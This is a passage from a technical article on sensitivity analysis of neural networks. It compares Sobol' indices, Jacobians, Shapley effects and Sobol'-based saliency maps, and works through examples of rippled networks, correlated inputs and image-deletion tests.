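| Sobol' index of $x_1$ | 1 | 0.998 |
| Sobol' index of $x_2$ | 0 | 0.002 |
| $\nu_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\nu_2$ | 0 | 3.2 |

The irrelevant input has the larger mean squared derivative. Its derivative is also larger in absolute value than $x_1$'s at 74 percent of points, so a local analysis usually ranks the two inputs wrongly too. A better fit does not necessarily help. With the ripple $0.0002\sin(4000\pi x_2)$, $R^2$ rises to 0.9999998 but $\nu_2$ stays the same. *Estimating the Jacobian matrix of an unknown multivariate function from sample values* (Latrémolière, Narayanappa and Vojtěchovský, 2022) uses a similar sequence of waves, with shrinking amplitude and growing frequency, to show that functions can converge while their derivatives do not.

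The mean derivative is a stable summary of the derivatives. For a normal input, it equals the covariance between input and output divided by $\sigma_i^2$, so its error is at most the network's root-mean-square error divided by $\sigma_i$. Averaging cancels the ripple, but it also cancels real effects like that of $x_2$ in the running example.

### How accurate the network has to be

Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, turns the argument into bounds on the error in the indices. Let $\mathcal E = \sqrt{1-R^2}$ be the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the true output. The error in any first-order, interaction or total index is at most $\mathcal E$, or at most $\mathcal E^2$ if the index's true value is 0 or 1.

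| $R^2$ | Largest error in any index | Largest error if the true index is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

So the Sobol' indices of a mediocre network can be badly wrong. Panin proves that the bound is attainable. With independent standard normal inputs, let the true function be $f = 0.5x_1 + 0.87x_2$ and the network be $\hat f = 0.75x_1 + 0.43x_2$. Then $R^2$ is 0.75, but the network's variance shares are 75 percent for $x_1$ and 25 percent for $x_2$, while the true shares are 25 and 75 percent.

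The bounds also imply that an input must have some influence in the real system if its total index in the network exceeds $\mathcal E^2$. In the ripple example, $\mathcal E^2$ is 0.00240 and the network's total index for $x_2$ is 0.00239, so the index is no evidence that $x_2$ matters.

These guarantees require the error and the indices to be computed over the same input distribution. If no input is more than $k$ times as common in the sensitivity analysis as in the test data, the root-mean-square error can grow by a factor of at most $\sqrt k$. If the analysis samples inputs that the test data do not cover, the error can grow without limit. Miao and Matveev probably computed the diabetes network's indices from uniform, independent draws, so the network's accuracy on real patients does not show that those indices are accurate.

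### Does accurate prediction fix the derivatives?

*NeuralSens* repeats the claim, which it attributes to Beck (2018), that if a network predicts precisely enough, its derivatives will be the same whatever its structure and training. The ripple shows that no level of predictive precision guarantees this by itself.

The claim has some truth for smooth functions. Suppose the network's output is nowhere wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, and the slope of its error changes at a rate of at most $M$. A central difference of the error with step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon/t$, and it differs from the error's slope by at most $Mt/2$. Choosing the best step gives

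$$\left|\partial_i \hat f - \partial_i f\right| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon M},$$

except near the edges of the input range. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $M = 1$, the derivative is off by at most 0.2. For the ripple, $M$ is about 316 and the limit is 3.6. Even when $M$ stays fixed, guaranteeing a derivative ten times as accurate takes outputs a hundred times as accurate.

For classifiers, agreement on the labels guarantees even less about their gradients. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that for any two-class classifier there is another with identical labels and almost arbitrary gradients. To construct it, they take an unrelated bounded function and shift it up where the label should be positive and down where it should be negative. The shifts leave the function's gradient unchanged except very close to the boundary between classes.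 The two classifiers' scores differ, so the theorem does not directly contradict a claim about precise outputs.

To see what happens in practice, Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets, varying only the random seed. They drew 24 of the networks and compared the gradients of every pair at the same test points. They then repeated the experiment with networks whose training data differed by one example. As a baseline, they compared gradients at different points within a single network. These are the average rank correlations:

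| Dataset | Different seeds | One example removed | Different points, one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Seizure | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| German credit | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

The German credit result is weak evidence against the claim because the predictions were unstable too. At least two of the 24 networks disagreed about the label at 57 percent of test points. The seizure networks are a better test because they were about 97.5 percent accurate and all agreed on the label at 94 percent of test points. Even so, two networks' gradients for the same case were hardly more alike than one network's gradients for two different cases, though the networks' probabilities may have differed more than their labels did. On the other three datasets, much of the ranking stayed the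 same after retraining.

Gradient rankings can be more stable across training runs when they compare families of inputs rather than individual inputs. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied gradients to networks that plan vehicle routes, each trained with four seeds. Two training runs agreed on the most important stop only about half the time, partly because many stops had similar scores. Agreement on the most important family of inputs was between about 0.63 and 0.99, depending on the type of network and the routing rules.

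SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, does not solve the problem. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found considerable differences between the saliency maps of two independently trained networks with the same architecture, for every method tested. Across different architectures, SmoothGrad's maps were among the least similar.

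Sun, Egele and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembles of Neural Surrogates for Parametric Sensitivity in Ocean Modeling*, set out to estimate the derivatives of a physical simulation with respect to a parameter that governs mixing by small eddies. A large search over network designs produced a surrogate that predicted four of the five ocean variables better than their baseline network. They had no true derivatives to compare with, so they tested each network's derivative by using it to extrapolate to the next parameter value in the test set. The network with the best predictions gave the worst temperature extrapolations. This evidence is indirect, because the extrapolation also depends on the network's curvature and ordinary prediction error, but it suggests that choosing a network by its prediction error can be a poor way to get good derivatives.

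When the simulation is available, the network's Jacobian can be checked against it with little computation. *Surrogate Neural Networks to Estimate Parametric Sensitivity of Ocean Models* (2023) proposes a dot-product test with random vectors $v$ and $w$. Two runs of the simulation give a finite-difference estimate of $Jv$, and one backward pass through the network gives $\hat J^{\mathsf T}w$. If the Jacobians match, $w\cdot(Jv)$ equals $(\hat J^{\mathsf T}w)\cdot v$. The test needs several pairs of vectors because the two products could agree by chance for a single pair.

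### Smoother networks

Smooth activation functions remove one source of derivative error. A ReLU network can only approximate $x^2$ with straight pieces. Ten equal pieces between 0 and 1 can stay within 0.0025 of $x^2$, but their slope is off by 0.1 at the ends of each piece. A smooth activation lets the slope vary continuously, but it does not prevent ripples, because large weights can make any activation function steep.

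A gradient penalty reduces ripples by adding a multiple $\lambda$ of the mean squared gradient to the training loss. Suppose that training without a penalty would produce the rippled network above, and consider only functions of the form $ax_1 + b + c\sin(40\pi x_2)$, where training chooses $a$, $b$ and $c$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty shrinks the false ripple by a factor of about 159, but it also lowers the coefficient of $x_1$ from 1 to 0.89, underestimating a real effect by 11 percent. Penalising second derivatives instead would leave linear effects unchanged but flatten real curvature.

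### Training on derivatives

If the system's derivatives are available, the network can learn them along with the outputs. This is called Sobolev training, and its loss is

$$E\big[(f-\hat f)^2\big] + E\big[\lVert\nabla f - \nabla\hat f\rVert^2\big].$$

The ripple adds only 0.0002 to the first term but 3.2 to the second, so training now strongly penalizes it. *Towards Sobolev Pruning* (2023) points out that these derivatives are often easy to get by automatic differentiation of a simulation, although people who build surrogates tend to neglect them.

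They need not cost much. Many simulations find an output $y$ that solves a system of equations $R(x,y)=0$. Differentiating the system gives

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial y}\frac{dy}{dx} = -\frac{\partial R}{\partial x},$$

which is linear in the unknown derivative. *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* (2026) notes that Newton's method, a standard way to solve nonlinear equations, already uses the matrix $\partial R/\partial y$ at each step. For simulations with huge inputs and outputs, *Accurate, scalable, and efficient Bayesian optimal experimental design with derivative-informed neural operators* (2023) first reduces both to a few important directions and trains on the small Jacobian between them.

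Training on derivatives can improve a network's outputs as well as its Jacobians. *Derivative-informed neural operator acceleration of geometric MCMC for infinite-dimensional Bayesian inverse problems* (2024) built surrogates for inferring unknown quantities from measurements. Generating enough training data to reach a given accuracy, in either outputs or Jacobians, took at least 25 times less computation with derivatives than without, even counting the work of computing the derivatives. Berguin (2024), in *Jacobian-Enhanced Neural Networks*, also reports better accuracy from fewer training points in engineering design, where an optimiser follows the surrogate's slopes to improve a design.

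The Poincaré inequality, applied to the error $\hat f - f$, helps to explain why. If the errors in all the derivatives are small, the error in the output must be nearly constant, and matching the outputs removes the constant. Each gradient also supplies one number per input, whereas an output value is a single number.

None of this is possible for the Merced network, because sales records contain prices but not their derivatives. For such cases, Latrémolière and colleagues train a network to output the Jacobian itself. For pairs of nearby data points $a$ and $b$, it learns a matrix $\hat J(a)$ that makes $f(a) + \hat J(a)(b-a)$ close to $f(b)$. For the product $xy$, with both inputs between −1 and 1, the average relative error was 0.57 percent with 10,000 samples. For $x\,e^{-x^2-y^2}$ on a wider range, the error was 25 percent with 1,000 samples and 1.2 percent with a million. The samples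 contained no noise, and Latrémolière and colleagues did not compare their results with the derivatives of an ordinary network trained on the same data, so it is unclear whether their method is better than differentiating a well-fitted network.

### Averaging Jacobians over an ensemble

Averaging the Jacobians of an ensemble of separately trained networks cancels part of the error, because the networks tend to share the true effect and differ in their ripples. This method needs no derivative data. *Using Machine Learning for Model Physics* (2020), an overview of networks that replace parts of weather and climate models, calls finding a network's Jacobian an ill-posed problem and reports that ensembles significantly reduce both typical errors and extreme outliers.

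When several networks are averaged, the result depends on whether the Jacobians are squared before or after averaging. Suppose ten networks have the same ripple in $x_2$ but with independent random phases. Averaging the Jacobians and then squaring gives an expected $\nu_2$ of 0.32, well below $\nu_1 = 1$. Computing $\nu_2$ for each network and then averaging gives 3.2, the same as for a single network, because squaring removes the signs that would let the ripples cancel.

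In the experiments by Black and colleagues, the agreement between two ensembles' gradients rose steadily as the ensembles grew to 20 networks, but gradients that agree can still be wrong. Sun and colleagues came closer to testing accuracy when they found that an equally weighted ensemble of their ten best networks extrapolated better than the best single network. However, their baseline network also did better than the best single network, so the result is weak evidence that ensembles beat a well-chosen network. A large spread among an ensemble's members is a useful warning, but even when the spread is small, all the networks may share an error, for instance because they learned from the same sparse data.

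### When the network itself is the subject

If the question is about the network itself, the ripples are part of what the analysis should measure. Suppose a lender uses the rippled function to score applicants. Moving $x_2$ by 0.025 can raise the score by 0.04, as much as moving $x_1$ by 0.04. An applicant near the cut-off could be refused because of a difference in $x_2$ that has nothing to do with creditworthiness. The Jacobian correctly includes this sensitivity, and an auditor who smoothed it away or averaged it over other networks would be describing a model that the lender does not use.

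The same applies to differences between retrained networks. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates variation caused by an explanation method's random sampling from variation caused by retraining, which may reflect real differences in how the models behave. Automatic differentiation involves no random sampling, so two seizure networks with different gradients respond differently to small changes in their inputs.

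The stability of Sobol' indices is partly a drawback for an auditor. The lender's network has an index of 0.002 for $x_2$, which is correct because $x_2$ accounts for almost none of the variation in scores. But the projection that reduces the influence of small errors on the index also makes it nearly insensitive to a small, steep effect that could decide an individual case.

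## What happens when inputs depend on one another

Features in real data rarely vary independently. In Merced, for example, the last sale price, the land area and the tax bill presumably tend to rise together. According to Owen and Prieur's *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016), independence is extremely rare in observational data, and in engineering, limits on safety or cost can rule out some combinations of inputs. Palar and colleagues list highly correlated inputs among the characteristics of engineering problems that explanation methods handle poorly.

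When inputs depend on one another, the variance decomposition fails because its terms are no longer guaranteed to be orthogonal. Orthogonality relies on a term averaging to zero over one of its inputs while the others stay fixed. That average may now not be zero, because fixing the other inputs changes the distribution of the one being averaged over.

When inputs are correlated, the variances of the terms may not sum to the output variance, even for a function as simple as $f = x_1$. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, so that the mean of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is $0.8x_2$. The usual formulas then give $f_1 = x_1$, $f_2 = 0.8x_2$ and $f_{12} = -0.8x_2$, so the interaction term is nonzero although $f$ uses only one input. The three terms still sum to $f$, but their variances are 1, 0.64 and 0.64, which sum to 2.28, while the output variance is 1.

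### Why a total index can be smaller than a first-order index

The indices still exist, because conditional expectations do not require independence, but they are no longer shares of the output variance. In this example the first-order index of $x_2$ is the variance of $0.8x_2$, or 0.64, although the network ignores $x_2$ and its derivative with respect to $x_2$ is zero everywhere. The total index of $x_2$ is 0, because $x_2$ adds nothing once we know $x_1$. The first-order index of $x_1$ is 1 and its total index is 0.36. Iooss and Prieur (2017) work through the same case in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. They conclude that if an input's total index is zero, the output can be computed from the other inputs alone, and a positive first-order index then shows that the input is correlated with them.

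In the running example, $f = x_1 + x_2x_3$, let $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8 and let $x_1$ remain independent of both. The product $x_2x_3$ now has variance $1 + 0.8^2 = 1.64$, so the output variance is 2.64. Given $x_2$, the expected output is $0.8x_2^2$. Since $x_2^2$ has variance 2,

$$S_2 = \frac{0.8^2 \times 2}{2.64} \approx 0.48.$$

Given $x_1$ and $x_3$, only the part of $x_2$ that $x_3$ does not predict can still vary. That part has variance $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so

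$$S_{T2} = \frac{0.36\,E[x_3^2]}{2.64} \approx 0.14.$$

The first-order index measures everything we learn about the output from $x_2$, including what we learn because $x_2$ predicts $x_3$, while the total index measures only what $x_2$ adds when we already know the other inputs. With independent inputs, the total index is never smaller than the first-order index, but correlation raises the first-order index and lowers the total index. Here the first-order indices sum to 1.35 and the total indices to 0.65, which reverses the usual order.

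$\nu_2 = E[x_3^2]$ is still 1. With the constant for a standard normal input, the Poincaré bound for $x_2$ is 1/2.64 ≈ 0.38, which is below the first-order index. A small mean squared derivative therefore no longer implies a small first-order index. For $f = x_1$, the bound for $x_2$ is 0 while the index is 0.64. The total index is still bounded if the constant comes from the distribution of $x_2$ given the other inputs. Here that constant is 0.36, and the bound equals the total index.

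### Breaking the dependence or keeping it

An analyst with dependent inputs has to choose between sampling them independently and preserving their joint distribution. Ordinary pick-freeze sampling treats them as independent, because it combines columns from two unrelated samples. On the correlated running example, it would return a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1/2 for $x_2$, the same values as without the correlation. About one draw in 40 would have $x_2$ above 1 and $x_3$ below −1, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 in the data, so the network would be extrapolating at those points.

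Sampling dependent inputs independently can make the results depend on network behaviour that no data has tested. Suppose a town has equal numbers of small inland houses, small shore houses and large shore houses, priced at $200,000, $300,000 and $600,000, but no large inland houses. Two networks fit all these prices, but one values a large inland house at $300,000 and the other at $900,000. If size and location are sampled independently, with their actual frequencies, one in nine sampled houses is large and inland. Location's first-order index is then 30 percent for the first network and 0.5 percent for the second. Kucherenko lists a related weakness of SHAP, that it can give too much weight to improbable cases.

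Independent sampling is still useful for describing the function separately from the structure of the data, and it gives an index of exactly zero to any input the network ignores. It suits a designer who can set each dimension of a part freely and so has no reason to preserve the correlations in a file of old designs. But it is hard to defend for a network that values existing houses, because the indices would depend on houses that don't exist.

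Keeping the dependence avoids houses that don't exist but makes the calculation harder. A total index requires drawing the second value of $x_i$ from its distribution given all the other inputs. In the correlated running example, this means drawing $x_2$ as $0.8x_3$ plus noise with standard deviation 0.6. With real data, the analyst has to model this conditional distribution, and errors in that model affect the index. In the town above, a large house has only one possible location, so redrawing its location always gives the same value.

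First-order indices are easier to estimate because sorting an existing sample into bins preserves the dependence. One analyst could therefore report a first-order index of 0 for $x_2$ using pick-freeze sampling, while another reports 0.48 for the same network using binning.

Another option is to treat correlated inputs as a single input. Together, $x_2$ and $x_3$ account for 62 percent of the variance and $x_1$ for 38 percent, and the variance decomposition holds again because the two groups are independent. Iooss and Prieur find this unsatisfactory when someone needs results for individual inputs, but it seems the safest choice when the groups are meaningful, as when one contains several measurements of a house's size.

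### Shares that include covariance

Some researchers have instead repaired the decomposition. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) requires each term to be uncorrelated only with the terms for subsets of its own inputs. The pair term for $x_1$ and $x_2$ must be uncorrelated with the two single-input terms, but those two may be correlated with each other. The share of a term $f_u$ then includes its covariance with the rest of the function:

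$$S_u = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_u) + \mathrm{Cov}(f_u,\, f - f_u)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

*ANOVA decomposition of conditional Gaussian processes for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2013) applies this formula to a surrogate. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) reports the variance and covariance parts separately, which seems wise because the two parts can have opposite signs.

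The shares sum to 100 percent, but some can be negative. For $f = x_1 + 2x_2$ with standard normal inputs and a correlation of −0.8, the output variance is 1.8. The share of $x_1$ is (1 − 1.6)/1.8, or −33 percent, and the share of $x_2$ is 133 percent. Owen and Prieur object that an input the function ignores would rank above $x_1$, because its share would be zero. They also point out that the theory behind the decomposition excludes data with impossible combinations of inputs, like the missing inland houses, and even excludes correlated normal inputs.

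### Shapley effects

Shapley effects avoid negative shares by applying the Shapley value to variance. The value of a group of inputs is the variance it explains, $\mathrm{Var}(E[f \mid x_u])$. An input's Shapley effect is the increase in explained variance when that input is added to the group, averaged over all orders in which the inputs could be added and divided by the output variance. Adding an input never reduces the explained variance, so no effect is negative. The effects always sum to 1.

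Owen and Prieur recount that Owen derived this measure for independent inputs in 2014 and that Song, Nelson and Staum advocated it for dependent ones in 2016. In the independent running example, $x_1$ adds half the variance whenever it joins. The input $x_2$ adds nothing if it joins before $x_3$ and the other half if it joins after. Each case occurs in half the orders, so the Shapley effects of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. For any independent inputs, the Shapley effect divides the variance from each interaction equally among the inputs involved and lies between the first-order and total indices.

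| Function and inputs | Input | $\nu_i$ | First-order | Total | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ correlated at 0.8 | $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| | $x_2$ | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.32 |
| $x_1+x_2x_3$, independent | $x_1$ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | $x_2$ or $x_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $x_1+x_2x_3$, with $x_2$ and $x_3$ correlated at 0.8 | $x_1$ | 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
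| | $x_2$ or $x_3$ | 1 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.31 |

When inputs are dependent, an input's Shapley effect can fall outside the range between its two Sobol' indices. Iooss and Prieur study the running example with a correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$ instead. When the correlation is 0.7, $x_3$ has a first-order index of 0.245 and a total index of 0.255, but a Shapley effect of 0.29.

A more serious objection, which *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes, is that Shapley effects do not show whether an input's importance comes from interaction or dependence. If $f = x_1$ and the ignored input $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.71 with $x_1$, then $x_2$ has a Shapley effect of 0.25. It has the same Shapley effect in the running example with independent inputs, where holding $x_2$ at zero removes half the variance.

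Whether an input that the network ignores should have a positive Shapley effect depends on the question. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) applies the method to fairness. If a lender's network uses income but not ethnicity, and the two are correlated, ethnicity has a positive Shapley effect. This is informative about unequal outcomes, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the network uses ethnicity. A Shapley effect near zero is easier to interpret. Iooss and Prieur take it to mean that the input contributes little to the output variance, even through interactions or dependence on other inputs.

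The exact calculation requires the explained variance of every group of inputs, which is infeasible to compute for the Merced network. Song, Nelson and Staum instead sample the orders at random. With the settings they recommend, which Iooss and Prieur also use, 10,000 random orders of the 68 inputs would take about two million evaluations, and this is feasible for a small network. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) presents a method that needs only $(d+1)N$ evaluations for $N$ random orders of $d$ inputs. With dependent inputs, both approaches also require draws from conditional distributions, which may be harder to obtain than the evaluations.

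When a simulation is slow, Iooss and Prieur replace it with a faster surrogate model. On a three-input test function, the estimates were satisfactory when the surrogate explained 98 percent of the variance on new data, but they deteriorated quickly as that share fell to 88 and 78 percent.

If the causal order of the inputs is known, averaging over all orders is unnecessary. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) writes each input as a function of its causes and its own independent noise, then divides the output variance among the noise terms. For $f = x_1$ with a correlation of 0.8, the share of $x_2$ is 0 if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and 0.64 if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. Its Shapley effect, 0.32, is the average of the two. The method assumes that no unobserved factor influences several inputs at once, which would be hard to justify for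 house prices or medical records.

### What the Jacobian avoids and what it does not

Computing a Jacobian does not require the inputs to be independent, because the Jacobian is a property of the network at one point. If the network ignores an input, the derivative with respect to that input is zero, however strongly the input is correlated with others. Averages such as $\nu_i$ can use the rows of a dataset as they are, so the network is evaluated only at observed inputs.

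A partial derivative still describes a step along one coordinate, and that step can lead to inputs unlike any in the data. Suppose both networks for the town without large inland houses interpolate linearly in each input between the four kinds of house. At a small inland house, the derivative with respect to size is 100 for one network and 700 for the other. Although the town has small inland houses, each derivative depends on the network's predictions for larger inland houses, which the town doesn't have.

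Near-duplicate inputs make individual partial derivatives hard to determine from data. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, the functions $x_1$ and $100x_1 - 99x_2$ agree on all the data, but their Jacobians are (1, 0) and (100, −99). Training on that data cannot determine which one a network learns. The derivative along a direction in which the data vary is much better determined. For example, raising both inputs together changes either function at a rate of 1. The Shapley effects are also the same for both functions, 1/2 for each input, because each input alone determines the output.

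### Derivatives that follow the dependence

A derivative stays closer to the data if the other inputs move as they typically do when $x_i$ changes. *On dependency models and dependent generalized sensitivity indices* (2021) provides a way to describe this movement, a dependency model, in which the other inputs are a function of $x_i$ and independent noise. For two standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.8, the model is $x_1 = 0.8x_2 + 0.6z$, where $z$ is standard normal. The derivative of $f = x_1$ with respect to $x_2$ is then 0.8 with $z$ fixed, instead of 0 with $x_1$ fixed. Its square, 0.64, equals the first-order index of $x_2$.

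Lamboni and Kucherenko (2026), in *Active subspace methods and derivative-based Shapley effects for functions with non-independent variables*, mention this derivative but prefer another. They collect the rates at which the inputs move together in a matrix $J^d$ and define the dependent gradient as

$$\mathrm{grad}(f) = \big((J^d)^{\mathsf T}J^d\big)^{-1}\nabla f.$$

They then use it in place of the ordinary gradient to compute mean squared derivatives, active subspaces and the derivative-based Shapley value. They motivate this with the same function, $f = x_1$, whose ordinary gradient (1, 0) makes $x_2$ look unimportant. They consider this wrong when the inputs are correlated, but (1, 0) is the right answer for someone asking which inputs the network uses.

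The dependent gradient is also difficult to interpret. With a correlation of 0.8, the matrix $J^d$ has ones on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and the formula gives about (12.7, −12.3). The component for the ignored input is almost as large as the component for the input that determines the output, but has the opposite sign. Both grow in magnitude without limit as the correlation approaches 1. The simpler derivative of 0.8 is easier to interpret because it is the average change in the output that accompanies a unit increase in $x_2$.

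Lamboni (2026), in *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects*, uses dependency models to restore the ordering that correlation destroys. The method rewrites the function in terms of independent variables, once for each relevant order of the inputs, and averages the resulting Sobol' indices. In the correlated running example, placing $x_2$ first gives

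$$f = x_1 + 0.8x_2^2 + 0.6x_2z_3,$$

in which $x_2$ contributes a variance of 1.28 alone and 1.64 in total. Placing $x_3$ first leaves $x_2$ represented by its own noise $z_2$, which contributes 0 alone and 0.36 in total. Averaging and dividing by 2.64 gives a main index of 0.24 and a total index of 0.38, on either side of the Shapley effect of 0.31. Lamboni proves that this bracketing always holds. The main indices and interactions also sum to 1: here 0.38 for $x_1$, 0.24 each for $x_2$ and $x_3$, and 0.14 for the interaction that remains after the rewriting.

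The method takes up to about 1.1 million evaluations for eight mutually dependent inputs and a sample size of 1,000, so Lamboni also derives upper bounds from the largest absolute partial derivative. In the running example, $x_3$ can be arbitrarily large, so that derivative has no maximum and the bound is useless. Lamboni's test case is a sum of three correlated normal inputs. Its derivatives are bounded, but the bound again uses the weight $F(1-F)/(2\rho^2)$, whose average is infinite for a normal input. The finite bounds in Lamboni's plot therefore cannot be exact. The average diverges only logarithmically, so an estimate from a finite sample could easily look stable.

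## Variance shares for a single image or sentence, tested against gradients

Sobol' indices usually describe a network over a population of inputs, but they can also explain a single prediction. The inputs are then randomly altered versions of one image or sentence, and the indices divide up the variance that the alterations cause in the output.

In the running example, $f = x_1 + x_2x_3$, suppose each input at the point (1, 2, 3) is multiplied by its own random number $m_i$, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The output becomes $m_1 + 6m_2m_3$. The total indices are 0.05 for $x_1$ and 0.55 for each of $x_2$ and $x_3$, whereas all three were 1/2 under the standard normal distribution. If each multiplier is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, the indices are 0.04, 0.64 and 0.64. The type of alteration is therefore part of the indices' definition, just as the input distribution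 is for any Sobol' index.

For very small alterations, the indices depend only on the gradient. Adding independent noise with a tiny standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input keeps the function almost linear over the range of the noise, so the output variance is about $\sigma^2\sum_j(\partial_j f)^2$ and the index of input $i$ approaches

$$\frac{(\partial_i f)^2}{\sum_j (\partial_j f)^2}.$$

At (1, 2, 3) the Jacobian is (1, 3, 2), which gives indices of 1/14, 9/14 and 4/14. When the inputs are multiplied by factors that stay just below 1, the indices similarly approach the normalized squares of gradient times input, which are 1/73, 36/73 and 36/73. Local Sobol' indices and gradients thus differ mainly in the size of the input changes they cover.

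### A grid of random masks

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, a 2021 paper by Fel, Cadène and colleagues, applies this idea to image classifiers. Analysing every pixel separately would take too long, because a typical classifier image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, and pick-freeze sampling with only 32 rows would need 1.6 million runs of the network. Fel and colleagues therefore divide the image into an 11 × 11 grid and treat each of the 121 cells as one input.

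Each cell gets a random number $M$ between 0 and 1, and every pixel value $x$ in the cell becomes

$$xM + (1-M)\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed baseline, such as black. At $M = 1$ the cell keeps its original content, at $M = 0$ it is uniformly black, and in between it is faded. The paper calls this inpainting, although it fills in nothing from the surrounding picture.

The masks follow the pick-freeze design with 32 rows from a quasi-random sequence, so each image takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs. The network scores the class of interest for every masked image, and Jansen's estimator converts the scores into a total index for each cell. Interpolating between the 121 indices gives a smooth map the size of the image.

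Each grid cell is about 20 pixels wide, so the method can't distinguish two details inside the same cell. A cell that already has the baseline colour gets an index of exactly zero, because fading it doesn't change the image. With a black baseline, the method would therefore miss a black ball, as gradient times input does.

### The results on photographs in 2021

Fel and colleagues compared their maps with those of other methods on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The deletion test replaces pixels with grey, starting with those that the map ranks highest, and tracks the network's score for the class. A rapid fall gives a low score, which is better. The insertion test starts from a grey image and restores the pixels in the same order, and here a high score is better. These are the results for two of the four networks:

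| Method | Deletion, ResNet50V2 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50V2 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.233 | 0.166 |
| Plain gradient | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.363 | 0.303 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.264 | 0.237 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.445 | 0.374 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.141 | 0.118 | 0.524 | 0.438 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.115 |
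| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.546 | 0.484 |
| Sobol' total index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.370 | 0.313 |

Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records the drop in the score. RISE covers many regions at once with random masks and averages the masks, weighted by the scores they produce. Grad-CAM uses gradients, but only at the last convolutional layer, where the network represents the image on a coarse grid.

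On deletion, the Sobol' indices did much better than the plain gradient for both networks in the table, but not for a third, EfficientNet, where the scores were 0.104 and 0.105. They did better than Integrated Gradients only on ResNet50V2, by 0.002, and did worse on the other three networks. On insertion, they did only slightly better than the plain gradient for the two networks in the table, and much worse than SmoothGrad, which averages gradients.

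The choice of test therefore matters a great deal. Fel and colleagues prefer deletion because it uses images close to the original and because the first few pixels dominate the insertion score. But they acknowledge in their appendix that the first few pixels also dominate the deletion score.

A third test, the pointing game, checks whether the highest point of a map falls inside the box people drew around the object. With a ResNet50 network on the Pascal VOC photographs, the Sobol' maps succeeded 89.6 percent of the time and the plain gradient 72.3 percent, while always pointing at the centre of the image would succeed 69.6 percent of the time. On the harder COCO photographs, the figures were 57.3 percent for the Sobol' maps, 35.0 for the gradient and 27.8 for the centre. A Sobol' map took about 6.4 seconds to compute and a gradient about 0.03.

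The pointing game measures whether a map agrees with human annotations, not whether it reflects what the network uses. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a map that correctly highlights the water fails the test.

### What deletion rewards

A correct gradient can do badly on the deletion test. Consider

$$h(x,y) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) + 0.1y$$

at the point (2, 1), where the part that depends on $x$ has levelled off. The derivatives are 0 and 0.1, so the gradient ranks $y$ first. But setting $y$ to zero lowers the output only from 1.1 to 1.0, while setting $x$ to zero lowers it to 0.1. Random multipliers between 0 and 1 would attribute 99 percent of the variance to $x$, and so earn the better deletion score. The gradient is still right about small changes, but deletion tests how much the output depends on a feature being there at all.

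The result also depends on what replaces the deleted features. In the running example at (1, 2, 3), replacing $x_2$ with a baseline of 0 lowers the output from 7 to 1. If the baseline is 2, the current value of $x_2$, the output doesn't change, and a map that ranks $x_2$ first would score badly.

Deletion probably gives Sobol' maps a further advantage because both involve replacing parts of the photograph with a constant colour, whereas the plain gradient uses only the intact photograph. However, masking regions does not guarantee a good deletion score, since occlusion also masks them and scored worse than a random order on all four networks.

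Fel and colleagues suggest that RISE does better than occlusion because it captures interactions between regions. But ignoring interactions would not normally make a ranking worse than random. A reversed ranking would produce a high deletion score together with a low insertion score, so a fault in the setup is also possible.

Comparing total with first-order indices gives better evidence for interactions, because both come from the same masks. On ResNet50V2, total indices scored 0.121 on deletion and first-order indices 0.170. Sampling error may still explain part of the gap. The 121 first-order indices sum to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.008, and with only 32 rows the estimation errors could easily be larger. The total indices need relatively few runs, as their deletion score was already 0.123 after 1,968.

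### Coarser gradients and larger steps

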